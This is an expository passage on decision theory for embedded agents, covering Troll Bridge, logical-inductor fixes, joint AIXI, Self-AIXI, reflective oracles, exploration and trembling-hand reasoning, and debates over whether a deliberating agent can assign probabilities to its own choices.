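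Demski replies with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. Demski says that a player has to work out a move's consequences before judging whether it is foolish. After some debate, he concedes that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence of more mistakes to come, but he thinks that inference makes no sense if the move looks foolish only because of those expected mistakes. He also allows that the proof-based agent might be closer to the sensible case, but maintains that the probabilistic agent is wrong.

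Another comment distinguishes what an observer should infer from what the agent should do, which the other comments treat as one question. An observer who sees the agent crossing should infer that its logic is inconsistent, but the agent should not use that inference when deciding whether to cross. This distinction explains why both sides find their view obvious. It also places the fault in evidential reasoning, which treats supposing "I cross" the same way as observing that someone has crossed. But according to Demski, some defenders of proof-based decision theory think it makes perfect sense for the agent to act as if it controlled PA's consistency, and they regard the problem as unfair.

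### Ways to cross the bridge

Every version of the argument relies on some form of the chicken rule, so removing the rule would stop the argument. But the agent would then be open to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent might decide when to use the rule and switch it off at the bridge, but nobody in the discussion describes such an agent in detail.

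Another commenter suggests that the agent could notice this line of thought is dangerous and stop pursuing it. Demski answers that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other estimates are still poor. If the agent wrongly judged a useful line of thought to be harmful, it would have no way to find out.

A more developed proposal loosens the connection between proof and belief. The 2018 post *Passing Troll Bridge* first examines why a logical inductor would fail. The standard algorithm limits each trader's bets according to what the trader could lose. Once PA has proved a sentence, buying shares in it can't lose money, so even a very poor trader can buy enough to outweigh all the other traders. So a proof that the bridge will explode would make the agent believe it and stay. Löb's theorem needs this link from proof to truth, and the post concludes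 that a standard inductor can apparently end up refusing to cross.

The same loophole applies to the two bills. A rich trader can make the $10 bill look worthless, but only until PA proves what the bill pays. After that, a poor trader can buy without limit. The post therefore rejects an argument that different logical inductors could settle on different bills. Like Eisenstat's repair, the loophole doesn't help an agent that must choose before the proof appears.

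The post closes the loophole by also using a trader's wealth to limit how many shares it can move. It then adds a rich trader, the enforcer, that supports crossing. The enforcer buys shares in a successful crossing once they cost less than 51 cents, and will spend its whole budget before the price falls below 50.5 cents. While the enforcer's money lasts, the agent expects at least 0.505 from crossing, which is more than the 0.5 it gets by staying. Traders who sell to the enforcer receive at most 51 cents for a share that pays $1 unless the crossing was exploratory. They usually lose money, because the agent now crosses by choice on most days.

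The result depends on two unproved assumptions: that the agent does not learn about explosions faster than about successful crossings, and that the enforcer, with high probability, never runs out of money. The post's author is confident of the second because gamblers who keep making losing bets eventually go broke, but does not prove the version of this claim needed here.

This method also has drawbacks. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it, although the author says that all the theorems in the original paper still hold. The new limit lets any sufficiently rich trader resist a proof, including one that makes the $10 look bad. The designer must also know in advance which action the enforcer should support. The author calls the solution "horribly hacky". Demski objects that agents should generally respect proofs more closely, because doing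 so earns a guaranteed profit, and that this method gives no principled reason to make an exception for the bridge.

### Counterfactuals that are not conditionals

Under Demski's own proposals, the agent fully respects proofs, but they do not determine its choice. In what he calls permissive CDT, the agent's expectations about what would happen if it took each action do not come from conditional probabilities. The only firm requirement is that they match what happens when the agent does take the action. Such an agent could have a proof that crossing gives −10 and still expect 10 from crossing. If it crossed, it might have done so because crossing looked good, so crossing no longer implies that it had a bad reason.

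The drawback is that false expectations about untaken actions can survive. Demski gives a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box, up to $10 in the opaque one and a perfect predictor. Suppose the traders with most of the money believe that the contents of the opaque box don't depend on the choice. The agent takes only the opaque box and gets $10. Those traders now believe it would have got $11 by taking both, although it would have got $1. A conditional bet on taking both boxes would be void, but bets on what taking both would have yielded stay open, and a trader who correctly bet on $1 probably loses its money. The agent therefore may never learn to one-box. Demski also rejects permissive CDT because he thinks a bookmaker could exploit any gap between its expectations and its conditional expectations.

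He therefore wants the two kinds of expectation to agree in practice without agreeing by definition. Suppose both give 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The Löbian argument starts by supposing a proof that crossing is bad. This lowers the conditional expectation but need not lower the other, so the agent can still cross for a good reason. The argument therefore fails, no such proof appears, and the conditional expectation also stays at 10, which leaves no difference between the two expectations for the bookmaker to exploit.

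A troll could respond by punishing any agent whose two expectations would differ under the supposition. Demski considers this problem impossible, because the troll would punish every agent that doesn't reason evidentially, and evidential agents refuse to cross anyway.

The remaining difficulty is finding rules that make the expectations agree. One option is a new kind of conditional bet. An ordinary conditional bet combines a bet that the agent crosses and succeeds with a bet that it stays, which covers the loss if it doesn't cross. A proof that crossing fails makes the first bet worthless, so the conditional probability of success falls to 0. Demski would replace the two bets with a single contract that pays if the agent crosses and succeeds, and refunds the stake if it stays. Traders could then keep pricing the contract by the record of actual crossings, even after a proof that crossing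 is bad. This means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability even where its denominator is above 0, and Demski expects the agent would still need the chicken rule. When he published the proposal in 2021, he had not yet constructed such a contract.

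## Agents that model their own actions without forced exploration

The learning agents in the previous sections used an exploration step to keep the probability of every action above zero. AIXI, the idealised agent that considers all computable environments, doesn't need this step to get a prediction for every action. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes an action as input and gives probabilities for the next percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI can therefore enter an action it will never take and still get a prediction, though the prediction may be badly wrong, as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

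The drawback is that AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. An agent like AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, planning each time to behave properly, because it assumes it will carry out whatever it plans. An agent that predicted its own actions from experience could learn to stay out.

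### One prior over actions and percepts

The most direct way to make AIXI predict its actions is to give it a single prior over the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses ν_1, ν_2 and so on each predict both what the agent will do and what it will perceive. After a history h and an action a, joint AIXI predicts the next percept e with

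ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w_i(h, a) × ν_i(e | h, a),

where w_i(h, a) is the current weight of hypothesis i. This weight depends on the action, because a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's action better than its rivals do. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own action as evidence about the world, as evidential decision theory recommends.

This can prevent joint AIXI from learning even a very simple environment. Suppose each action is 0 or 1, and the percept always copies the action. AIXI has a hypothesis with this rule, which never loses weight, whatever the agent does. But joint AIXI's hypotheses also have to predict the actions, so a hypothesis with the correct rule can lose weight by predicting the actions badly. Building on earlier work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns the rule. Infinitely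 often, the probability it gives to the correct percept is below 1 by at least some fixed amount.

Joint AIXI's prior can assign some probability to the sequence stopping, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to the correct percept, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to there being no further percept. Normalising the prior means dividing by the total for the two percepts, 0.601, which raises the probability of the correct one to 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, the prior learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but this is an open problem.

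Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave. The first assumes that an adversary picks the actions, whereas joint AIXI picks its own and may never produce a harmful sequence. The harmful sequences are not computable, but neither are joint AIXI's choices, so it might still produce one. The second theorem concerns only percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. An agent that always took the $5 could predict every percept correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if it took the $10.

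Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes the agent. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning therefore don't apply, and both theorems treat the actions as if an adversary chose them.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a way for an agent's hypotheses to include the agent itself. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including ones that consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than a given number p.

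Such a device seems to lead to a contradiction. A program could use the oracle to check whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, it is wrong because the program never outputs 1, and if it always answers no, it is wrong because the program always outputs 1.

The definition avoids this by letting the oracle answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time and the oracle makes no mistake. Garrabrant's self-predicting program reaches a similar balance when its price settles at the threshold.

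An agent can also use the oracle to choose between actions. Suppose it values taking the $5 at 0.5 and taking the $10 at 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(1 + value of the $10 − value of the $5) / 2,

which is 0.75, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. If the answer is yes, it takes the $10. If the two values were equal, the probability would be exactly one half, and the oracle could pick either bill at random. The values can depend on other programs that consult the oracle, including other agents of the same kind. The agent's policy is now itself a program with access to the oracle, so it can appear in its own list of hypotheses.

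The oracle also handles programs that run forever without giving an output. It divides their missing probability arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1, so that each hypothesis's probabilities add up to 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* counts this as a drawback because the arbitrary split affects the agent's predictions.

### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other during a repeated game. Each player has a prior over what the others might do. If the prior gives positive probability to what the others really do, a condition called a "grain of truth", the player's predictions of the game's course converge to the correct ones.

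A prior over a large set of policies rarely meets this condition. Suppose player 1 has a list of policies player 2 might follow, and works out a best response to its beliefs. That response may be missing from player 2's list. If player 2 adds it, player 2's own best response may change to a policy missing from player 1's list. Adding this policy changes player 1's best response, and so on. The players need a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs about which policy on it the other player follows.

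*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a list of all programs with access to a particular reflective oracle. A Bayesian agent can use the same oracle to calculate its beliefs about these programs and its best response to those beliefs, so its own policy is also on the list. The paper also shows that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can make a series of guesses at each answer that eventually settles on the right one, though the program can't tell when this has happened.

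A grain of truth makes the agent's predictions accurate for the actions it takes, but they may still be wrong for the actions it doesn't take, and a Bayesian agent with a dogmatic prior has no reason to try those. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore prove their convergence result for agents that use Thompson sampling, which sometimes makes them act on hypotheses they don't consider the most likely. In any unknown computable environment with several such agents, the agents approach a Nash equilibrium: each agent's policy gets arbitrarily close to a best response to the others' policies, with probability approaching 1.

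Kalai and Lehrer got a similar result without Thompson sampling because their players see every move and know their own payoff for each combination of moves. Such players can't believe that an untried move leads to hell whatever the others do. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the result no longer holds when agents also have to learn their rewards from experience.

### An agent that plans one step ahead

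Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), learns to predict its own policy. It has one set of hypotheses about the environment, which it updates on percepts, and another about its policy, which it updates on actions. It values an action by the reward it expects from taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest value.

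AIXI searches through all its possible future plans, while Self-AIXI optimises only its next action. Self-AIXI may still end up behaving like AIXI. At first, choosing the best next action improves by one step on the behaviour it predicts for itself. Once it has learned to predict this improvement, choosing again adds a second step, and then a third.

The proof that this process works assumes that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues didn't give an example where this holds, but reflective oracles provide one. The proof also assumes a limit on how badly the agent can misjudge itself in situations that its policy avoids. Wyeth calls this second assumption "reasonable off-policy", and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls it "sensibly off-policy".

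To state the second assumption, call the difference between the best achievable value in a situation and the value of the agent's predicted behaviour the gap. Both values are calculated from the agent's beliefs about the environment. On average over the situations the agent reaches, the assumption requires that

largest gap after any action ≤ (1 + α) × gap after the agent's own action,

where α is a positive number smaller than 1/γ − 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much.

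To see why this would be enough, suppose the agent already predicts its own policy accurately. Today's gap is then at most γ times the largest gap that any action could lead to tomorrow. By the assumption, that is at most c = γ(1 + α) times tomorrow's gap after the agent's own action, where c is less than 1. The same holds on each later day, so today's gap is at most c^n times the gap n days from now. Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so gaps never exceed 1. If c is 0.95, for example, looking 100 days ahead shows that today's gap is below 0.006, and looking further ahead makes the bound as small as we like.

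### Sink or swim

Wyeth objects that the second assumption is hard to interpret and practically assumes the conclusion. He illustrates this with an example suggested by the forum contributor Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

The best plan is to jump in and swim. AIXI would find this plan if it knew the environment, because it assumes it will make the best choice at every later step. An agent that plans one step ahead has to predict what it would actually do in the water, with no experience of being there.

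Suppose a day on the first island is worth 0.5, including the day the agent jumps. Every later day is worth 1 if the agent swims and 0 if it sinks. If γ is 0.9 and the agent thinks it would swim with probability p, it values jumping at 0.05 + 0.9p.

| Predicted probability of swimming | Value of jumping | Value of staying | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.50 | stay |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.50 | stay |
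| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.50 | jump |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | jump |

If the agent were in the water, it would see that swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0, so it would swim. The true probability of swimming is therefore 1 in every row. But in the first two rows the agent never jumps, so it never learns this. Its mistaken estimate is a spurious counterfactual about the agent itself, since it may know everything about the water and the islands.

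The example also supports the objection to the second assumption. An agent that stays ashore gets 0.5 when it could get 0.95, a gap of 0.45. In the water, its gap would be 1 − p. With γ at 0.9, the assumption requires the gap in the water to be less than 1.11 times the gap ashore, which is true only if p is above 0.5. But an agent with p above 0.5 would jump, so the assumption rules out every agent that stays ashore. It does not explain how an agent could come to trust itself.

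One could design the agent to assume that it will follow its plans, but then it would be like the robot that keeps going back into radioactive rooms. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off is unavoidable. Unlike the robot, the swimmer has no good reason to doubt that it will do what it plans, but it has no experience from which it could learn this. An exploration step that made it jump would help, because it would then swim by choice. But if the exploration step also operated in the water, it might make the agent sink.

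### A prior that is never zero

Wyeth proposes an agent called self-reflective AIXI. It has a single prior over actions and percepts, like joint AIXI, and plans one step ahead, like Self-AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, and its own policy is one of them, so it learns to predict what it will do and perceive.

The prior gives every finite history a positive probability. This prevents division by zero even if the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of what it will do. But it doesn't make the agent's expectations accurate for actions that its policy would not choose.

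For example, suppose the agent on the island is 99 per cent sure that it runs a program that never jumps. If it conditions on jumping, it has to discard this hypothesis, and its expectation then depends entirely on the remaining 1 per cent, which may consist mostly of programs that jump and sink. The expectation is well defined, but it is based on programs that the agent is almost certain it does not run. Wyeth leaves open what happens in general when learning drives the probabilities of some actions very close to zero.

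Combining the two priors into one doesn't avoid this problem. Wyeth argues that, with a reflective oracle, the single prior and Self-AIXI's two separate priors agree up to a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate beliefs about itself and the world can approximately learn that the two are connected, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that the two are not connected.

The agent's estimates do become accurate if exploration comes from another source, such as a hardware fault that sometimes replaces the action the agent chose. If every action always has at least some fixed probability of occurring, the agent learns the value of each action in a future where such faults continue, and in the limit its choices are close to the best available. Wyeth admits that he is "smuggling in a free exploration rate". The fault must cause no other damage, unlike the cosmic rays in the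 first section, which made the better action look bad.

Wyeth tried to show that self-trust would be enough for an agent without such faults. His theorem states that an agent in a deterministic environment does almost as well as possible if it is almost certain what the environment is like and almost certain that it will keep choosing the best next action by its own estimates.

He later added a notice that the theorem is currently broken. The proof works forwards through the agent's future and replaces each of its choices with the best one available. This step fails because the agent may underestimate actions it doesn't take, and so may not choose the best one. He thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might repair the proof, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

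### Planning every future action

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also studies agents with joint beliefs. Each of their hypotheses is a universe, which includes both the agent and its environment. The mixture of these universes, ρ, therefore contains a self-model, ρ(a | h), and an environment model, ρ(e | h, a).

The agent can plan without using the self-model. For any policy π it might follow, it calculates the probability of a future by multiplying together, at each step,

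π(a | h) × ρ(e | h, a).

The embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected reward. An agent that follows it would jump into the water if its environment model were correct, because it would plan to swim once it was there. But unlike AIXI, the agent treats each of its actions as evidence about which universe it is in.

The calculation works only if every history has a positive probability under ρ, a condition the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy this condition. But if this were the only universe in which the agent took the $10, the agent would expect a random result from taking it.

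Joint beliefs can also give the agent a reason to change its behaviour without exploring. The paper describes two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agents don't know that they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other following the same policy as itself, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior.

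Let c be an agent's current probability that the other is a copy, and let x be the probability that an independent opponent would cooperate. The two actions are worth:

- cooperating: 2c + 2(1 − c)x
- defecting: 1 + 2(1 − c)x

Cooperating is therefore better when c is above one half. Both agents start by defecting, but c rises every round because a copy always makes the same move, while an independent opponent might not. In the next table, α is 0.1. The prior gives 5 per cent of its weight to the policy that always defects, and the weight on other policies that have only defected so far halves each round.

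| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Advantage of cooperating | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.80 | defect |
| 1 | 0.17 | −0.65 | defect |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.44 | defect |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.21 | defect |
| 4 | 0.50 | +0.01 | cooperate |

The last probability is slightly above one half. Both agents cooperate in the fifth round, see each other do so, and cooperate from then on. Neither had cooperated before, so their expectations about cooperating came from their beliefs about how similar they were. These expectations were correct because the agents really were copies.

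With α below about 0.048, the same agents would defect forever. Each agent's probability that the other is a copy would never reach one half, because the policy that always defects explains the same moves. They would never try cooperating, so they would never learn that it gives a higher payoff. The paper argues that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a large α, since the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

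### What happens without the off-policy condition

Planning every future action is even more demanding than planning a few, so *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also considers agents that plan k actions and use their self-model to predict the rest. Self-AIXI does this with k = 1. All the results below assume that the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty.

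| Number of actions planned | Sensibly off-policy condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | satisfied, with some further conditions | approaches the best response to the agent's beliefs |
| fixed | not assumed | may never approach it |
| grows without limit | not needed | approaches the best response to the agent's beliefs |

The second row comes from a counterexample based on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. For any fixed k, there is a computable environment and a programming language for describing hypotheses with which the agent never approaches the best response. The same construction works for Self-AIXI, which disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that any reasonable set of hypotheses would satisfy the condition. One can object that the programming language is unnatural, as with the original dogmatic prior, but a preference for simple hypotheses isn't enough to guarantee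 self-trust.

An extended version of the island example shows why planning further ahead helps. Suppose the swim takes ten strokes, the agent could sink at any stroke instead of making it, and it expects to make each unplanned stroke with probability 0.9. The other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and sinking is worth 0, with no discounting. If the agent plans only the jump, it estimates a 35 per cent chance of arriving, so it stays. If it plans the jump and the first four strokes, only six strokes are left unplanned. Its estimate rises to 53 per cent, and it jumps. If the swim took twenty strokes, the same agent would stay ashore. But an agent that keeps lengthening its plans will eventually plan far enough ahead for a swim of any fixed length.

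The paper's other way of including an agent in its own hypotheses also requires limited planning. It replaces the reflective oracle with one that answers questions only about the agent's mixture of hypotheses, and it ignores programs that run forever instead of assigning them an arbitrary output. The proof that this oracle exists limits how often a program can consult it before each output, so the agent can't plan its whole future exactly. But it can plan further ahead and more accurately over time, which is enough for the result in the last row.

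However, a best response to the agent's beliefs is a good policy only if those beliefs are correct. The paper proves that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make every agent's policy a best response and are never contradicted by what happens. For example, always taking the $5 can be a best response to such beliefs, even for an agent that plans its whole future, as long as it believes that taking the $10 would be disastrous.

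The paper concludes that agents need robust exploration to correct such beliefs. It suggests adapting Thompson sampling to agents with joint beliefs, but leaves this for future research.

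## Whether sound decisions should need random actions

People take a $10 bill over a $5 bill without first grabbing bills at random, so it may seem odd that an agent should need random actions to make the same choice. Some researchers regard exploration as a stopgap until there is a better theory.

### The case for calling exploration a stopgap

In the forum post *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018), Stiennon argues that improving exploration can bring back the problem it was meant to solve. Exploration misleads an agent whose predictor can't detect when the agent is exploring. Exploring at an early stage of the inductor fixes this, but the later stages can identify the action the agent didn't choose and give it a negligible probability, so the agent again has no well-founded expectation about that action.

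A commenter under the post goes further and calls exploration a hack. When someone objects that almost all bandit algorithms explore, the commenter replies that bandit problems are repeated, so an early pull gives the learner information it can use in later rounds, whereas exploration in a one-shot problem only makes the agent's expectations well defined. The commenter would rather use the uncertainty an agent naturally has before it finishes thinking, when it could still find a good argument for any of its options.

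The distinction fits an agent that cares about later rewards, but such an agent can explore whenever it expects the information to increase those rewards, without a fixed ε. Garrabrant's agents maximize only the present day's utility, so exploring only lowers what they maximize, even in a repeated problem. The claim about one-shot problems also needs qualifying, because an agent that chooses only once can learn from simpler versions of itself that explored.

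One difficulty with relying on unfinished thinking is that the uncertainty may not last. An inductor that has seen the agent take the $5 on 1,000 days can be almost certain of the next choice before the agent starts thinking about it.

The other difficulty is that an agent's reasons for an action can distort its expectations. Suppose a $10 bill has a 10 per cent chance of being genuine, and the agent will take it only after finding a proof that the bill is genuine. The agent then expects $10 if it takes the bill. But without the proof the bill is worth $1 on average, so an agent that acted on the $10 expectation before finding the proof would usually get nothing. A theory based on unfinished thinking would have to separate the value of an action from the agent's reasons for taking it. Random exploration does this automatically, as long as nobody responds to the agent's reasons.

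### Stiennon's test environment

Stiennon's post proposes a decision problem in which an agent does well only if it has good expectations about its actions. For each action, the agent forecasts a probability distribution over what would follow. The environment, rather than the agent, then selects the action. It usually selects the one with the highest expected utility according to these forecasts, but a small fraction of the time it selects an exploratory action.

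The agent receives a prior and an observation. The prior correctly describes how the agent behaves in this environment, including how often it takes each action. Because that behaviour in turn depends on the prior, the definition relies on a fixed point, where the prior and the behaviour agree. The observation may reveal whether the environment is about to explore. Stiennon judges the agent by the utility it gets and by how accurately it forecasts the action the environment takes.

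Suppose the $10 bill is counterfeit on 60 per cent of days, and the observation reveals both whether the bill is genuine and whether the environment will explore. An agent that ignores the observation can get its forecasts by conditioning the prior on each action, because exploration gives every action a positive probability. It values the $10 bill at $4, so it chooses the $5 every day. An agent that used the observation well would choose the $10 on days when it was genuine, and average $7 when not exploring.

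But suppose the agent updates on everything it observes. It now knows that the bill is genuine and that the environment won't explore. If the prior implies that it takes the $5 in this situation, taking the $10 has probability 0 and the agent can't condition on it. In this example, it could use the information about the bill and ignore the information about exploration. The general problem is harder because a single observation may combine both kinds of information in a way the agent can't easily separate.

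The post leaves the design of a successful agent for future work. The test also relies on exploration, because an agent's forecast for an action counts only when the environment takes that action. A commenter under the post accepts this for now, arguing that where an agent's open-mindedness comes from is a separate question from how it should form its expectations.

### The trembling hand

The phrase "trembling hand" comes from game theory, where the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a similar device in 1975. He supposed that each player might make a mistake, as if their hand trembled, so that every move had a small positive probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in games with such mistakes, as the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero.

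An outside firm again earns 5 by staying out of a market, 10 by entering if the established firm shares the market, and 0 by entering if there is a price war. The established firm earns 10 if the outsider stays out, 6 if it shares and 2 if it fights. This time the established firm does plan to fight if the outsider enters. The outsider therefore stays out, and the established firm loses nothing by its plan because it never has to fight. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the established firm would do better by sharing if the outsider did enter.

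Now let the outsider enter by mistake with probability ε. The established firm's expected payoffs are:

- plan to fight: 10(1 − ε) + 2ε
- plan to share: 10(1 − ε) + 6ε

Sharing is better by 4ε, which is positive for every ε above 0, so the established firm plans to share however rare mistakes are. The outsider then does better by entering. The equilibrium in which it stays out exists only when ε is 0.

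The limit can depend on which mistakes are more likely. Suppose the outsider could enter on a large or a small scale, and the established firm can't tell which. If large entry by mistake has probability ε and small entry has probability ε², the chance that an unexpected entry is large is ε/(ε + ε²), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. If the probabilities are swapped, it approaches 0. Selten requires an equilibrium to survive only one such sequence of shrinking mistakes, so the method guarantees the established firm a well-defined belief but doesn't always determine which one.

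Selten's players know the payoffs, so they can use the trembling hand purely as a way of reasoning, calculating the consequences of a mistake that never happens. A learning agent doesn't know the consequences, so it has to actually take exploratory actions. A tremble also doesn't help in Newcomb's problem if the predictor doesn't foresee it.

### Whether an agent would keep its exploration step

If exploration is only a stopgap, an agent that can edit its own program might remove it. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that the agent would do so because exploration can lead to catastrophe, and uses AIXI to illustrate the point. AIXI's plan already includes any experiment it considers worthwhile, so adding random actions can't improve the plan by AIXI's current beliefs.

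The argument shows what the agent would do, but not that it would be right. Suppose two agents face the $5 and $10 bills every day and explore 5 per cent of the time. Utility is again a tenth of the amount taken. One agent has learned that the $10 has a utility of 1, so it loses 0.5 each time it explores by taking the $5, or 0.025 a day on average. The other wrongly estimates the utility of the $10 at 0.01, so it believes it loses 0.49 each time it explores by taking the $10, or 0.0245 a day on average. By their own estimates, both agents would gain almost the same amount by removing exploration, but only the second would lose its chance of nearly doubling its utility.

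A reply under *Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent would keep an exploration step if the step was useful and the agent could recognize this. The agent might see that it needs the chicken rule to reason about alternatives at all. It would then have a reason to keep the rule even though it expects never to use it.

The reply compares this choice to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. What the agent would do if it saw a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it sees no such proof. An agent that considered only its current situation would have no reason to follow the rule after seeing the proof. To follow it, the agent has to value its policy's effect on other situations.

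The reply suggests that the same may apply to exploration, but warns that the analogy could fail. Much of what researchers know about self-modifying agents that reason by proof depends on Löb's theorem, which doesn't hold if "PA proves φ" is replaced by "φ has probability at least 0.95". One difference is that probabilities, unlike proofs, can't be chained without loss. If φ and "φ implies ψ" each have probability 0.95, the probability of ψ may be as low as 0.90.

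I find the reply more convincing about keeping expectations defined than about correcting them. An agent can tell from its own code that it would otherwise divide by zero. It can't tell in the same way that its estimate for the $10 is wrong, because if it could, it would already have a better estimate. It would need more general evidence, such as a record of exploration overturning its confident estimates in other problems.

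### Whether a deliberating agent can bet on its own choice

An exploration step that responds to predictions assumes that an agent can assign a probability to an action while deciding whether to take it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is possible. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two claims. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all.

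Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the main defenders of the strong thesis. They start from the idea that a person's probability for an event is the rate at which that person would bet on it. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.45 should be equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if the event happens.

Spohn argued in 1977 that bets can't measure the probabilities people assign to their own actions. Suppose an agent prefers a $10 bill to a $5 bill, and someone offers it a bet that it will take the $5. If the bet costs $12 and pays $18, accepting it and taking the $5 yields $11 in total, so the agent should do that. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, the total is only $7, so the agent should refuse the bet and take the $10. Both bets cost two thirds of what they pay, so the agent's decision depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds. The agent therefore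 has no betting rate for taking the $5.

Rabinowicz objects that this assumes the agent is certain it will take the $5 after accepting the larger bet. If it has doubts, the odds still matter. To be certain, it would need to be sure of its own rationality, which the weak thesis seems to rule out.

Levi's argument combines the bet and the action into a single choice. An agent that prefers the $10 can also buy a bet that pays $1 if it takes the $10. At any price up to $1, buying the bet and taking the $10 is at least as good as taking the $10 alone. The agent's betting rate for taking the $10 is therefore 1, and if this is its probability, it is certain that it will take the $10. For Levi, an option that the agent is certain it won't take is not available to it. Only the options that are rational to choose remain, so the rules of rational choice no longer exclude anything.

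Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if there is any doubt that they will change lanes. Similarly, an agent shouldn't pay $1 for the bet if it might take the $5 after all. Levi answers in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that the agent controls both parts of the combination, which leaves no room for such doubt. He adds that a deliberating agent can coherently have probabilities for its options, but they are useless if it can't use them to calculate expected values.

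Rabinowicz concludes that bets are a poor way of measuring these probabilities, not that the probabilities don't exist. He suggests that they could in principle be measured by having the agent commit to a bet at a fixed price without any idea whether it will have to buy or sell. The commitment gives it no motive to take or avoid the action. If it thinks it will take the $5 with probability 0.3, it should accept a price of $3 for a bet that pays $10 if it does. At $4 it would expect to lose $1 if it had to buy, and at $2 it would expect to lose $1 if it had to sell. A cautious agent therefore accepts only the price that matches its probability.

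In an agent built on a logical inductor, traders place the bets and the agent's program chooses the action. A trader's bet that the agent will take the $5 doesn't give the agent a reason to take it, because the trader's winnings are not part of the agent's utility. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, imagine a similar arrangement in which a person carries a digital assistant that predicts the person's actions. They agree that the combined system has probabilities for those actions, but they consider it largely a matter of terminology whether these count as the person's own beliefs.

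### What self-prediction is for

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, holds that beliefs about one's own decisions are part of deciding. As Liu and Price explain his view, an agent's confidence that it will decide on an action rises or falls as the action looks better or worse, and it has decided once it is certain. Such beliefs are self-fulfilling, so the agent needn't base them on its past behaviour. But Joyce also thinks that the probability of an action should not affect how good the agent judges the action to be. He thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am unlikely to do this, so I should do it".

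An exploration step follows this pattern, since the agent takes an action because it is unlikely to do so. The step avoids the fallacy because it involves no claim about the action's value, but the agent's reasons for acting no longer explain everything it does. An agent that settled a decision in Joyce's way, by becoming certain of it, would also trigger the exploration step just as it was about to act.

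On Levi's view, the agent has no probability to compare with ε. He would replace the usual formula with conditional probabilities that don't depend on the probability of the action. This avoids dividing by zero, but it leaves open where a learning agent should get its expectations about an action it never takes, and a false expectation about the $10 could last just as long.

Levi's view also excludes some of the problems on which exploration fails. In Newcomb's problem, write F for "the opaque box is full" and A for "the agent one-boxes". The laws of probability imply that

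P(A) = (P(F) − P(F | not A)) / (P(F | A) − P(F | not A)).

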